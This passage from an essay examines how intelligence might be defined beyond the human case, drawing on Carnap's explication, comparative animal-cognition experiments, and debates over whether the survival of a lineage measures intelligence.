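# Defining Intelligence Beyond the Human Case: Survival, Problem-Solving and Culture

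## What a definition of intelligence is for, and what makes one human-centred

Intelligence is an everyday word for a loose group of abilities, such as reasoning, learning, planning, understanding and finding a way out of trouble. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists study it but have never agreed on a definition. People apply the word first to one another. When they extend it to other species, they usually look for things humans do well, such as solving puzzles, making tools and building up knowledge. Critics consider this biased. Some would judge a living thing by how flexibly it copes with its own surroundings, and others by how long its species lasts.

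The choice of definition can change which organisms rank as most intelligent. Take a human, a crow, a horseshoe crab (an armoured sea animal more closely related to spiders than to crabs) and a bacterium. If we rank them by the puzzles they solve, the human comes first and the crow second, with the other two far behind. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), summarising a meeting of neuroscientists in *NSF Workshop Report*, describe crows that make tools to suit the job and use tools to get food out of awkward places. Ranking by accumulated knowledge gives much the same order, but the human lead is far bigger. Crows learn from one another and pass some of what they learn to the next generation, but they accumulate far less than humans do. A horseshoe crab hatches from an egg its mother left in the sand and has nobody to learn from. Ranking by time survived reverses the order. Bacteria have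 existed for more than three billion years, horseshoe crabs for about 445 million, crows as a genus for some millions, and *Homo sapiens* for about 300,000.

### A definition as a proposal

Someone who ranks the bacterium as most intelligent and someone who ranks the human first can agree on every fact about both. They disagree about what the word "intelligent" should refer to, and observing bacteria further won't settle that. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that many questions of the form "what is X?" were like this. He approached them through explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that is more useful in science. He set out this method most fully in 1950.

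Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, divides explication into two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, by specifying which use of the word is meant and giving examples that clearly fall under it and examples that clearly don't. The second is to introduce a replacement with explicit rules for its use. Because the old concept is vague, replacements can be more or less satisfactory than their rivals, but none can be the correct one.

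Carnap's example was *fish*. The everyday concept once covered more or less whatever swam in the sea, including whales, and it served fishmongers well. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales, which Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This didn't mean that whales had never been fish in the fishmonger's sense. Zoologists had learned a good deal about whales, and by excluding them they could make more generalisations about the remaining animals.

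Carnap judged a replacement concept by four tests, each a matter of degree. Chen (2026) uses them in *On the universal definition of intelligence* to look for a definition that fits both humans and AI systems. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. Chen's example of a definition that fails this test is the time someone takes to run 100 metres. The new concept should also be exact. The Cambridge Dictionary's "ability to understand and learn well" is not very exact, because "understand" is about as unclear as "intelligence", and "learn well" can mean different things for a person and a machine.

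Carnap's third test is fruitfulness, which means that a good concept appears in many general laws. He mentioned psychologists who had defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, found no laws that connected the scores with anything else, and eventually abandoned the quantity. Chen also asks whether researchers have the resources to run the test, and whether those who do better in it also tend to do better in similar situations outside it. Carnap used his last test, simplicity, mainly to choose between concepts that were otherwise about equally good.

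Chen first applies all four tests to the psychologist Edwin Boring's view that intelligence is whatever IQ tests measure. This definition is reasonably exact, and it has been very fruitful for studying people, since scores correlate with school results and much else. But it leaves out cats, dogs, infants and anyone else who cannot read the questions, and Boring himself called it narrow. It is also less simple than it looks, because a score is a weighted combination of many subtests, scaled against other people's scores. An IQ score may therefore be a good enough explication of intelligence for comparing schoolchildren but useless for comparing a child with a crow.

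Nobody can judge a definition without knowing its purpose. In *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, Veit and Browning (2026) imagine an engaged couple quarrelling over their wedding list. One counts distant relatives who live nearby as family, while the other excludes even close relatives who live abroad. A dictionary will not help them, so they have to ask what they want the word for. Veit and Browning separate scientific purposes from moral ones and show, with the concepts of health and animal welfare, that the two can conflict. They could easily conflict over intelligence too. A biologist may want a concept that helps to predict behaviour, while a campaigner wants one that picks out the animals that deserve protection, and a definition that suits one may not suit the other.

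This freedom has a limit. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing one concept with another leaves the original problem unsolved and is only "to change the subject". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language, so a problem that disappears under more precise wording was never a real one. That answer works for some disputes, but it helps less when a biologist defines intelligence as lasting a long time and then announces that bacteria are more intelligent than people. Most of her listeners will understand the word in its old sense, and she has shown nothing about intelligence in that sense. She would have to show that her concept still fits most of the ordinary cases, or give it another name.

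There may also be no single old sense. Carnap found that people arguing over "probability" used the word for two concepts, how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis and how often an event happens in the long run. He thought that no broader concept could cover both, and that people who argued about probability without saying which they meant were bound to get stuck. "Intelligence" could also turn out to refer to different concepts that no broader one covers.

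### The usual description

One of the descriptions of intelligence that researchers quote most comes from a newspaper. In the autumn of 1994, *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray about IQ and American society, had set off a furious public argument. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson thought that many of the book's critics were misreporting the science, so she drafted a 25-point statement, which the *Wall Street Journal* printed that December with 52 signatures. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994) describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning both quickly and from experience. This capability is broader than book learning or skill at tests, and means "catching on", or making sense of one's surroundings and working out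 what to do.

Gottfredson invited 131 academics to sign the statement but did not let them revise it. A hundred replied in time, and 48 of those declined for various reasons, only four because they disputed the idea of general intelligence. This is decent evidence of agreement within one community. The invited academics came from fields ranging from anthropology to personnel selection, and she does not mention researchers who study animal behaviour among them. The statement's description of intelligence is followed by the claim that intelligence tests measure it well, and the rest, including the much-disputed claims about racial groups, is about people.

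The 52 experts' description never mentions humans, though, and a crow can solve problems and learn from experience. Gogola and colleagues reprint it in a table of definitions and complain that the field has relied too heavily on human cognition. For their own discussion, they prefer a shorter definition by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter, the ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. Whether the experts' description is human-centred depends on what exactly Gogola and colleagues are objecting to.

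### Three ways of being human-centred

A critic who calls a definition of intelligence human-centred may mean that someone arrived at it by listing what clever people do and generalising. The critic may also mean that the definition relies on human tests, so that a crow has to do well at tasks from a human laboratory or school. Or the complaint may be that the definition uses a human idea of success, so that a creature counts as intelligent only to the extent that it produces the sort of thing people value, such as a solved equation or a working machine.

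The 52 experts' description draws on human examples, and its signatories had human tests in mind. It is harder to say whether its idea of success is human-centred, because the description includes both working out what to do, which leaves open what the creature is trying to do, and grasping complex ideas, which leaves that much less open.

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner draws a similar distinction for research on animal minds. Methodological anthropocentrism, as he calls it, means setting animals tasks at which humans excel, without considering the animals' own abilities or way of life. Evaluative anthropocentrism means calling animals intelligent, or interesting, only if they behave just like us. The first matches human tests and the second, roughly, human success. Semantic anthropocentrism is subtler. Many psychological terms are vague, and researchers who have to draw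 a line somewhere draw it at the human level because humans are the example they have in mind. Buckner compares this to judging baldness, where people who have just been thinking of Patrick Stewart will set the limit at fewer hairs than people who have just been thinking of Cher.

A further objection is that every definition comes from human minds and human senses. In *Three Types of Anthropocentrism*, a work on environmental philosophy, Mylius calls reliance on human senses perceptual anthropocentrism. He distinguishes it from the descriptive kind, which takes the human as its reference point, and the normative kind, which privileges humans or assumes that they are superior. Perceptual anthropocentrism applies to every definition of intelligence, and to physics as well, so it cannot be a reason for preferring one definition to another.

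A definition can avoid one kind of human-centredness and still have another. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) lists freedom from anthropocentric bias among its requirements, and it defines intelligence without mentioning any species, as the ability to produce further examples of a concept after being given some. One illustration is ChatGPT making pictures in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. ChatGPT succeeds if human judges, or automated critics, cannot reliably tell its pictures from the originals. But in this case people chose the concept and may well do the judging, and it is hard to see how the same test could be run on an animal such as a horseshoe crab.

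An experimenter can just as easily produce the opposite mixture, by taking the task from an animal's life but applying their own idea of success. For example, they might base a test entirely on a crow's natural foraging and still give marks only for using a stick.

In *Intelligent Behaviour*, Coelho Mollo argues that a notion of intelligence must not favour one species in advance. If humans are the standard, he argues, people who study apes, bees and machines have no concept in common, and they may miss kinds of intelligence that go with very different bodies. But he also requires the notion to serve a purpose that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already serve, so he resists views that count nearly every organism as intelligent, which are neutral but not very useful.

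### Individuals, groups and lineages

The three rankings of human, crow, crab and bacterium compare individuals in the first case, groups in the second and lineages in the third. A single crow can solve a puzzle, but whole societies took many generations to accumulate what is in a library. A lineage is a line of descent, either a species or some larger group, followed through its ancestors and descendants. The horseshoe crab's lineage has lasted 445 million years, but an individual crab lives for about two decades and a bacterium may divide within the hour, so an individual human outlives both.

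Psychologists nearly always define intelligence with the individual in mind. Corazza and Lubart (2020), in *Intelligence and Creativity*, define it for an individual actor who pursues goals effectively in some context. Coelho Mollo leaves room for collectives, and an ant colony is an obvious candidate. Corazza and Lubart also warn that two definitions must be at the same level to be compared. Comparing intelligence with creativity is worthless if intelligence is defined by its mental components and creativity by a celebrated career.

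Their subject is human psychology, but the warning also applies to comparisons between species. Suppose someone says that humans are the most intelligent animals because they have been to the Moon, and someone else answers that humans may wipe themselves out within a few centuries, whereas horseshoe crabs have survived for 445 million years. The second claim doesn't answer the first, because the Moon landing was the work of a group and extinction would be the end of a lineage. Neither is evidence of how intelligent any particular person or crab is. Many arguments about human and animal intelligence switch between individuals, groups and lineages in this way without anyone noticing.

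Lineages add another complication because somebody has to decide where each one starts. *Homo sapiens* is a single species, while horseshoe crabs are a group that includes several living species. The two share the same ancestors if traced back far enough.

Biologists have separate words for success at these different levels. Fitness is an organism's expected, rather than actual, success in surviving and leaving offspring in a given environment. If a freak storm kills one of two identical crabs, the survivor will leave more young, though the two were equally fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the success of Darwin's explanation by "survival of the fittest" depends on what fitness means. If it meant only the number of offspring an organism actually had, the theory could not explain why some organisms leave more offspring than others.

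Persistence is how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, not how long any individual lives. High fitness does not guarantee it. Birds well suited to a single island will leave many offspring, but their lineage can still end if the island floods. Persistence does not always depend on reproduction either. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, points to microbial communities and tumours, which persist although they do not clearly reproduce as wholes. Even when organisms do reproduce, their lineage may persist because of something that is not a trait of any one of them. Doolittle (2016) argues that selection can act on whole clades (an ancestor and all its descendants) and maintain properties that do not reduce to the traits of the species within them. A wide geographic range is a plausible example, since a clade can occupy several oceans at once,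 which no individual crab in it can do.

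## How human examples and tests bias comparisons between species

People tend to call an animal intelligent when it does something that people do. Palanca-Castan, Sánchez Tajadura and Cofré (2021), in *Towards an interdisciplinary framework about intelligence*, argue that researchers usually look for tool use or social skills, which are human specialities, and so underestimate animals with other bodies and nervous systems. They accept comparisons with humans, whom they consider the most intelligent systems we know, but object that a concept only humans satisfy is of little use to biologists. Human intelligence evolved by small steps from the abilities of earlier primates, and calling every other species "not intelligent" hides those steps.

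Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* that many psychologists still start from human cognition when they study other animals, although no physiologist treats human digestion as the natural starting point for understanding digestion in other species. As a result, in their view, these psychologists overrate skills that resemble our own. They also expect abilities to occur together as they do in humans, so that a species with one advanced skill should have the others.

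A species that is good at one cognitive task is often worse at others. Dogs are better than any other species at communicating with humans, but they cooperate poorly with one another, and wolves are better at using physical clues to find hidden food. Semi-solitary orangutans outperform chimpanzees at tasks that require self-control, even though chimpanzees live in complicated, shifting groups, which should favor all-round cleverness. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools, but ravens and keas (New Zealand parrots) do better at most string-pulling problems. The evidence on the crows is mixed, since they outperformed carrion crows in one set of physical tests. Bräuer and colleagues accept that abilities may cluster in some species, but they want researchers to assume that abilities are separate until someone shows otherwise.

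In their workshop report, Gogola and colleagues cite that paper and repeat its complaint, but they conclude instead that intelligence should be general. In their view, an animal that excels only at foraging might not count as intelligent. They think the bias has got worse, perhaps because of the push for medically useful research, and because modern laboratory tools exist for only a few species. Their survey of humans, macaques, ferrets, crows, octopuses, bees and flies includes an example of a low opinion of a species persisting without evidence. Researchers assume that ferrets would struggle to recognise themselves in a mirror or to understand what other ferrets intend, but nobody has rigorously tested either assumption.

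Octopuses have failed some laboratory tasks, but most experimental tasks suit land animals with backbones. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons lie outside its central brain, many of them in its arms. Gogola and colleagues suspect that experimenters have not yet asked octopuses "the right questions". One attempt is a Y-shaped maze that an octopus explores by touch, with a single arm. Octopuses learn to use the surface at the entrance, which is rough or smooth depending on which branch leads to food.

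### The world as another species finds it

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *umwelt* for the world as a species senses and acts in it. His best-known example was the tick, which has no eyes and waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off from their skin. Then it lets go, and if it lands on something warm, it feels its way to a bare patch and bites. The colours of the meadow and the song of the birds are not part of its umwelt. Palanca-Castan and colleagues hold that every living organism has an umwelt, however simple, and needs abilities suited to that umwelt.

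An animal can fail a test because it cannot sense the clue, or because it senses the clue but has no reason to care about it. Chimpanzees did poorly when experimenters had them beg for food from humans, which they do not do in the wild, and watched whether they took account of what each human could see. When Brian Hare and colleagues instead made two chimpanzees compete for food, the animals knew what their rival could see and even what it had seen earlier. In a later version, two chimpanzees sat on either side of a sliding table and competed for food on it. As Bräuer and colleagues point out, this is hardly natural either, but the chimpanzees only had to recognise it as a competition.

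Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He secretly put a spot of odourless red dye on a chimpanzee's brow and watched what the animal did in front of a mirror. A chimpanzee that uses the mirror to examine the spot passes, and many psychologists take this as a sign of self-awareness. Dogs fail, but they explore the world and one another mostly by smell, and they groom themselves much less than apes do. They have little interest in their reflections, though they can use a mirror to find food behind them.

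In 2017 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz, in *Smelling themselves*, replaced the mirror test's reflection with the dog's own urine and its dye with an added smell. She offered 36 pet dogs pairs of small tins and timed their sniffing. The dogs spent longer on their own urine when it contained a scrap of diseased tissue than when it did not, a large difference of 0.9 standard deviations. But they sniffed the tissue by itself for about as long, so they may just have liked the tissue. Horowitz then tested twelve dogs with aniseed oil instead. They sniffed the mixture longer than either their own urine or the aniseed alone, although the comparison with aniseed alone included only ten dogs.

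In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight*, Gallup objected that a dog will pay more attention to any familiar smell, including its owner's, once someone has changed it. A proper test would require the dog to identify where the smell came from, as a chimpanzee does when it points to the mark on its own face. Horowitz suggests adding a mark to the urine of another dog in the household, which would help to show whether dogs respond only to changes in their own scent or to changes in any scent they know. Until someone does that, her experiments show that dogs notice when their own smell has changed, but not that they recognise it as theirs.

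Even this scent test did not suit every dog. Many dogs without practice at scent games would not reliably approach the tins, so Horowitz recruited her first group from scent-work classes. Scent tests may also have suited male garter snakes better than females. *Sociality and self-awareness in animals* discusses these snakes as another possible case of self-recognition by scent. Males responded differently to their own scent and to that of a littermate on the same diet, while females did not distinguish their own scent from that of males. The females may have lacked the ability, or they may have cared less about the difference because males compete with one another more intensely.

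A detail of a test can decide its result, as it did with cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, report that 37 of 38 wrasse with a brown mark on the throat scraped it after seeing themselves in a mirror. A brown speck looks like a parasite. When the mark was blue or green, but otherwise the same, none of ten fish scraped it. Researchers who used only blue and green marks would have concluded that the species cannot recognise itself.

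Kohda and colleagues infer that many other failures may be false negatives, and they propose that the early ancestors of all modern vertebrates were already self-aware. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one species of fish. Sometimes a species still fails after researchers have tried to improve the test. When marmosets that already knew how to use mirrors were marked with chocolate cream, a food they love, instead of a meaningless mark, they tried to lick it off the reflection. Kohda and colleagues reasonably point out that nobody had first trained these marmosets to eat chocolate off parts of their bodies they could see. But if researchers can always find another flaw after a failure, no result will ever count against an animal. At the other extreme, Gallup and James Anderson argued in 2020 that only chimpanzees, and to some degree orangutans, had passed conclusively.

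A test can also be unfair to our closest relatives. In one experiment, animals chose between two plates of identical food. The experimenter would take one plate away if the animal ate from the other first, so an animal could eat from both only by starting with the temporary plate. Cleaner wrasse face this problem every day, because some of the fish they clean are visitors that will leave if they have to wait, while residents will stay. The wrasse did better than chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys. But capuchins learned the task readily when the experimenters coloured the food instead of the plates, or hid the food, and rats and pigeons managed it with a 20-second delay between choice and result. The first experiment was therefore not enough to conclude that wrasse are cleverer than chimpanzees. One could add up each species' scores over many umwelts, but somebody would still have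 to decide which to include and how much each should count.

### The ladder

Many twentieth-century comparisons had a more basic problem than their choice of task. Psychologists would test a fish, a turtle, a pigeon, a rat and a monkey, then read the results in that order as a history of how intelligence had evolved. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this practice in a paper subtitled "Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology". They traced it to the *scala naturae*, the old idea that all creatures can be ranked on a single scale with humans at or near the top.

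Evolution produces a branching tree, and living species are the tips of its branches. Monkeys did not descend from rats, or rats from pigeons. The ancestors of goldfish separated from ours more than 400 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since. If a goldfish does worse than a rat at some task, we can't tell from their scores alone whether the rat's ancestors gained an ability, the goldfish's ancestors lost one, or both changed.

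Hodos and Campbell wanted psychologists to keep comparing species, but to choose species that could answer their question. Someone who wants to reconstruct the history of an ability should compare several species within one branch of the evolutionary tree, preferably with help from fossils. Someone who wants to know what an ability is for can compare distant relatives that live in similar ways. Comparative psychologists have been slow to absorb this. As recently as 2025, *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, written by the editors of a collection of research, described the field as giving up the search for a hierarchy from "basic" to "complex" human-like processes and said that it now "treats each lineage as its own evolutionary endpoint".

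The argument shows that the ladder is wrong as a history of evolution, but some rankings still make sense. We can rank animals by running speed without supposing that the faster ones descended from the slower ones. To rank them by intelligence in the same way, we would need a single quantity to measure. One may exist, but the examples of dogs, orangutans and crows suggest that it would leave out a great deal.

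### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), the psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed decades of experiments and asked which of them had shown a real difference in intellect between species. A low score might mean that the animal could not see the lights properly, could not easily work the lever, or was not very hungry. Macphail called these contextual variables, and he would not accept a difference in intellect until experimenters had ruled them out. By that standard, he found no convincing difference among fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and non-human mammals. He therefore proposed, as a null hypothesis, that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent, and he attributed the human difference to language.

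Some cases supported Macphail's claim. In the 1960s the psychologist M. E. Bitterman trained animals to choose one of two options, then repeatedly switched which one was rewarded. Rats adjusted faster with each switch, but his fish did not. Rats seemed to have an ability that fish lacked, until goldfish also improved under different training conditions.

Critics objected that nobody could ever refute the hypothesis, because there is always one more contextual variable to blame. Failing to find a difference also does not show that there is none. Bitterman had already suggested a partial remedy. An experimenter cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common scale of hunger, but she can test both species at many levels of hunger. If the fish do worse at every level, hunger is probably not the reason. She would then have to do the same for eyesight, reward size and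 every other contextual variable, which could take a whole career.

Alan Kamil, who studied memory in birds, proposed a better approach: use an animal's way of life to predict what it should be good at, then test the prediction with several quite different tasks. Clark's nutcrackers bury pine seeds in autumn to eat through the winter, and can remember more than a hundred hiding places for months. They should therefore remember places better than related birds that store less, but not necessarily remember anything else better. In 1995 Kamil and colleagues tested nutcrackers and three species of jay on a screen. The nutcrackers were better than the jays at remembering locations but not colours. Poor eyesight or lack of appetite in the jays is unlikely to explain this, because either would have lowered their scores on both tasks.

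Macphail was still unpersuaded. In 2001 he and Johan Bolhuis argued that the evidence for specialised memory in food-storing birds was inconsistent, though further experiments can settle that dispute. Macphail's strongest point was that anyone who claims a difference in intelligence has to prove it, because a species that does badly on one task has shown only that it does badly on that task. He was less convincing when he concluded from the lack of good evidence for differences that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent. Vertebrate brains differ enormously in size and structure, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to run, so it would be surprising if none of those differences had affected intelligence.

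### Flattering the humans

A comparison can also go wrong because the experimenter has too high an opinion of people. Buckner calls this anthropofabulation, a blend of "anthropocentrism" and "confabulation", the psychologists' term for sincerely making up an account of one's own behaviour. It means judging animals against an exaggerated idea of how humans exercise an ability, and denying the ability to animals that fall short. For example, a sceptic may say that a chimpanzee doesn't really understand what its rival sees, because it is only reacting to the direction of the rival's head. But people also judge what others can see largely by looking at their heads and eyes, so by this standard most people wouldn't understand what others see either.

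Researchers can correct for this bias by measuring what humans actually do in a comparable situation. Psychologists used to describe adult humans as exceptionally patient among primates, but they had mostly tested people's patience with money. Bräuer and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Alexandra Rosati and others in which people were much less patient when the reward was food, and chimpanzees were more willing than adult humans to wait for a larger helping. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*, a review based largely on pigeon research, also proposes that simple processes found in other species may explain some behaviour that seems to set humans apart.

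Pigeons can do better than people at the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle in which a prize lies behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens one of the others to show that it is empty, and the player may then switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three. After practice, pigeons switched on nearly every trial. People tended towards probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it wins. Switching on two-thirds of trials wins about 56% of the time (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9), compared with 67% for always switching. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people may match probabilities because they keep looking for a rule that would be right every time.

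The pigeon beats the typical human player at winning prizes, but that doesn't mean pigeons understand probability better than we do. They learned from repeated rewards which choice won more often, whereas a person can prove that switching is better before playing a single round, even if most people don't. Experimenters have to decide whether they mean to compare success at winning prizes or understanding of probability, and they should not compare an average pigeon's performance with the best human reasoning.

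It can even be unclear which species has done better. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward and the other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. People often refuse offers they consider unfair. In a version for apes, chimpanzees accepted any offer above zero, the rational choice in textbook economic theory. But in a society that cares about fairness, refusing a bad offer may bring better offers later, so Bräuer and colleagues don't conclude that the humans were foolish. We may not be able to tell from a single round what problem a player was solving, or therefore whether they solved it.

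### Better tests, or a different standard?

Critics of human-centred research are largely right. Experimenters have underestimated animals by using the wrong sense, reward or situation, and have overestimated people by not testing them in the same way. However, the evidence in this section does not support replacing problem-solving with survival as the standard for intelligence, as some critics propose.

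Hare and colleagues replaced begging with competition but kept the same standard. The chimpanzees still had to work out what another animal could see and use that to get food. The octopus in the maze still had to learn which branch to take. Calling an older test unfair to octopuses means claiming that they have an ability the test failed to detect. Anyone who makes that claim needs some idea of what the ability is, and in these experiments it is the ability to solve a problem.

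The critics themselves do not define intelligence as survival. Gogola and colleagues write that animals' impressive abilities to survive and reproduce "do not necessarily equate with intelligence". Palanca-Castan and colleagues prefer to avoid the word "intelligence" and speak of purposeful behaviour, meaning behaviour directed at a goal. They compare systems by how much information they can get, how well they process it and how many different things they can do. By the last measure, a crab is far ahead of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, because a crab can catch prey, moult and dig holes in the sand. On this view, staying alive is one goal among many. Even a thermostat has a little purposeful behaviour, so the term covers much more than what most people mean by intelligence.

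Suppose an experimenter designed a puzzle for horseshoe crabs, with clues they could sense and a reward they wanted, and the crabs still did badly after she had spent years improving the puzzle. She would have good reason to think that horseshoe crabs are poor at solving problems of that kind. Someone who judges intelligence by survival could accept her result and still rank the crabs above humans, because their lineage has lasted much longer.

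## Survival of a lineage as the measure of intelligence

Anyone who ranks horseshoe crabs above people because their lineage has lasted longer needs an argument that connects lasting with intelligence. One version has four steps:

1. A fair standard for comparing species must not favour human traits.
2. Persistence applies to every form of life alike, since every lineage either continues or dies out.
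3. Persistence is therefore the fair measure of success.
4. Intelligence is whatever brings success.

If all of this is right, the lineages that have lasted longest are the most intelligent, and bacteria beat everyone.

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that persistence is the fair measure of a species' success. He says people tend to judge success by technology, culture and control over the environment. Human intelligence produces these things, so people who use them as the standard conclude that intelligence is the key to success. Measuring persistence instead avoids this circular reasoning. Klotz also calls persistence a precondition for every other kind of success, because an extinct species cannot achieve anything more.

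Other measures are just as neutral about brains, as Klotz acknowledges, and they rank different organisms first. Plants make up most of the living matter on Earth by weight, with bacteria second at about 70 billion tonnes of carbon. Insects have about 200 times as many species as mammals. Humans live on every continent, so they would do well on geographic range. Choosing between these measures may itself be a human value judgement. Calling persistence a precondition does not settle the choice, because a restaurant also has to stay open to serve good food, and the oldest restaurant is not necessarily the best.

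The claim that intelligence is whatever brings success is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", and a person can accept the preceding claims and still reject it. Most writers who admire long-lived lineages reject it or accept only part of it.

### Is it better to be smart?

In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996), the biologist Mayr and the astronomer Sagan argued over whether it was worth searching for radio signals from other civilisations. They agreed that life was probably common in the universe, but disagreed about how often it would become intelligent.

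Mayr based his argument on how rarely intelligence has evolved. For about two billion years the only life on Earth was bacteria and similar cells, and none of their lineages became intelligent. Animals later split into 60 to 80 major lineages, and only one of them, the chordates (vertebrates and their closest relatives), produced what he called genuine intelligence. He guessed that as many as 50 billion species had existed and that only one had founded a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved independently scores of times. Mayr could think of only two explanations for this rarity. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire.

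Intelligence could be rare because it is hard to evolve, and still be very useful to any species that has it. Brains use a lot of energy, and Mayr cited a suggestion that our ancestors could evolve such large ones only after they stopped living in trees, because mothers then had their arms free to carry helpless babies. Yet when Sagan wrote that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", Mayr replied that life on Earth refuted him, since bacteria, fungi and plants had never become smart. That refutes Sagan only if intelligence was easy to evolve, which Mayr had just given a reason to doubt.

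Sagan answered that bacteria and other single-celled organisms had become smart, because they are our ancestors. He also thought that a civilisation needs technology to last. He estimated that there was about a one in 2,000 chance of an asteroid or comet impact destroying civilisation in the next century. At that rate, a civilisation that lasted a million years could expect about five such impacts and would have to learn to prevent them. Mayr found this unrealistic and asked how surviving earlier impacts could have selected for skill in electronics.

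Neither Mayr nor Sagan measured intelligence by survival. Mayr denied that bacteria were intelligent but did not dispute that they had survived successfully. Sagan argued that intelligence helped civilisations to survive, which implies that he saw intelligence and survival as different things.

In *The Astrobiological Cat*, the biologist Slijepcevic later credited Mayr with the view that bacteria survive planetary catastrophes while human cleverness shortens a lineage's life by producing dangers such as nuclear war. Mayr did say in the debate that civilisations are always short-lived, but he based his case on how rarely intelligence had evolved, not on how long bacteria had lasted. Slijepcevic thinks both men were wrong about bacteria, which he considers intelligent. He relies mostly on what bacteria do, such as communicating, exchanging genes and regulating the planet's carbon cycle, and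 treats their 3.8 billion years of survival as further support. All of this could be true even if lasting a long time does not make anything intelligent.

Justin Gregg, who studies dolphin communication, comes closer to the argument that Slijepcevic attributes to Mayr. *What's so great about human intelligence?* (Gregg, 2022) summarises his book *If Nietzsche Were a Narwhal*. One of his examples is reasoning about causes. Crows become very nervous when a stick pokes out of a hole in a wall for no apparent reason, but not when they have first seen a person go behind the wall. They seem to infer that the person is moving the stick. In humans the same ability led to science, and then to weapons of mass destruction and climate change. Gregg suspects that crows would get into similar trouble if they became much better at reasoning about causes.

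Although the subtitle of Gregg's book refers to "human stupidity", he calls people intelligent and asks whether their intelligence is good for them. He does not define intelligence as survival. He is less convincing when he argues that language cannot matter much biologically because all other species manage without it. Most mammals also manage without echolocation, but an insect-eating bat that lost it would soon starve.

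### Equally good at survival

In *How do you define intelligence in the context of behaviour?*, Cashin-Garbutt and Kim (2023) put that question to 13 neuroscientists. One of them, Dmitriy Aronov of Columbia University, said that humans and other animals "are equally intelligent because we are equally good at survival". He also said he would rather talk about adaptation than intelligence.

Aronov's standard differs from one based on how long a lineage has lasted. If survival is all or nothing, all living species are tied and bacteria do not come first, so the standard is of little help in comparing them. It would also rank Neanderthals below barnacles because Neanderthals are extinct, even though they lasted for several hundred thousand years, made tools and buried some of their dead. Gilles Laurent, another of the neuroscientists, was more cautious about counting adaptations as intelligence.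 He called camouflage "beautifully adaptive" but said that it was probably not intelligent in the usual sense.

In an August 2025 post on his blog, Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy applies the word "genius" even more broadly, to essentially every living being. A Douglas squirrel behind his house eats mushrooms the size of its head, while Murphy's friends worry that he will poison himself with mushrooms even if he uses a guidebook. Chickadees adjust the size of their brains with the seasons so that they can remember where they have hidden thousands of seeds. Murphy imagines sending the people with the world's highest IQs into a wilderness without survival skills, books or the internet. He expects them to fail, or to succeed only by using techniques they have heard of, such as rubbing sticks together to make fire.

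Nobody has run this experiment, and it would be an uneven contest because the squirrel would be in the forest where its ancestors evolved, while the professors would be far from where theirs did. A squirrel dropped into the sea would do no better. The thought experiment does illustrate how much people depend on knowledge handed down by others. One reader objected that if survival is real genius, "bacteria win hands down" and Einstein's theories count for nothing. Murphy replied that he was not trying to make the two kinds of knowing equivalent, only to demote the cerebral kind, so he still recognises a kind of knowing that survival does not measure.

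The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019) defines intelligence in terms of adaptation. In *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, he holds that behaviour is intelligent in the biological sense if it helps a species, or its gene pool, to survive and thrive. By this standard, people who do well on IQ tests but damage their climate and build nuclear weapons are less intelligent than their scores suggest. Cockroaches have existed for about 300 million years, but Sternberg does not want to count them among the more intelligent species, so he widens "adaptation" to include changing one's environment and finding new environments, at which humans are far better than cockroaches.

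This avoids ranking cockroaches above humans only by giving up survival as the sole standard. Sternberg himself thinks cockroaches will almost certainly outlast us, so they would still rank higher if changing the environment counted only because it helped a species to last. To rank humans first, he has to value changing the environment for some other reason.

### Klotz's case against intelligence

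Klotz starts from many of the same facts as Sternberg but describes them differently. He defines general intelligence as flexibility across many kinds of situation, and judges it by behaviour rather than by some quantity inside the head. He first notes in its favour that the human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand people 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and that humans have settled deserts, tundra and remote islands. But he argues that these achievements are too recent to show that general intelligence works as a biological strategy over millions of years.

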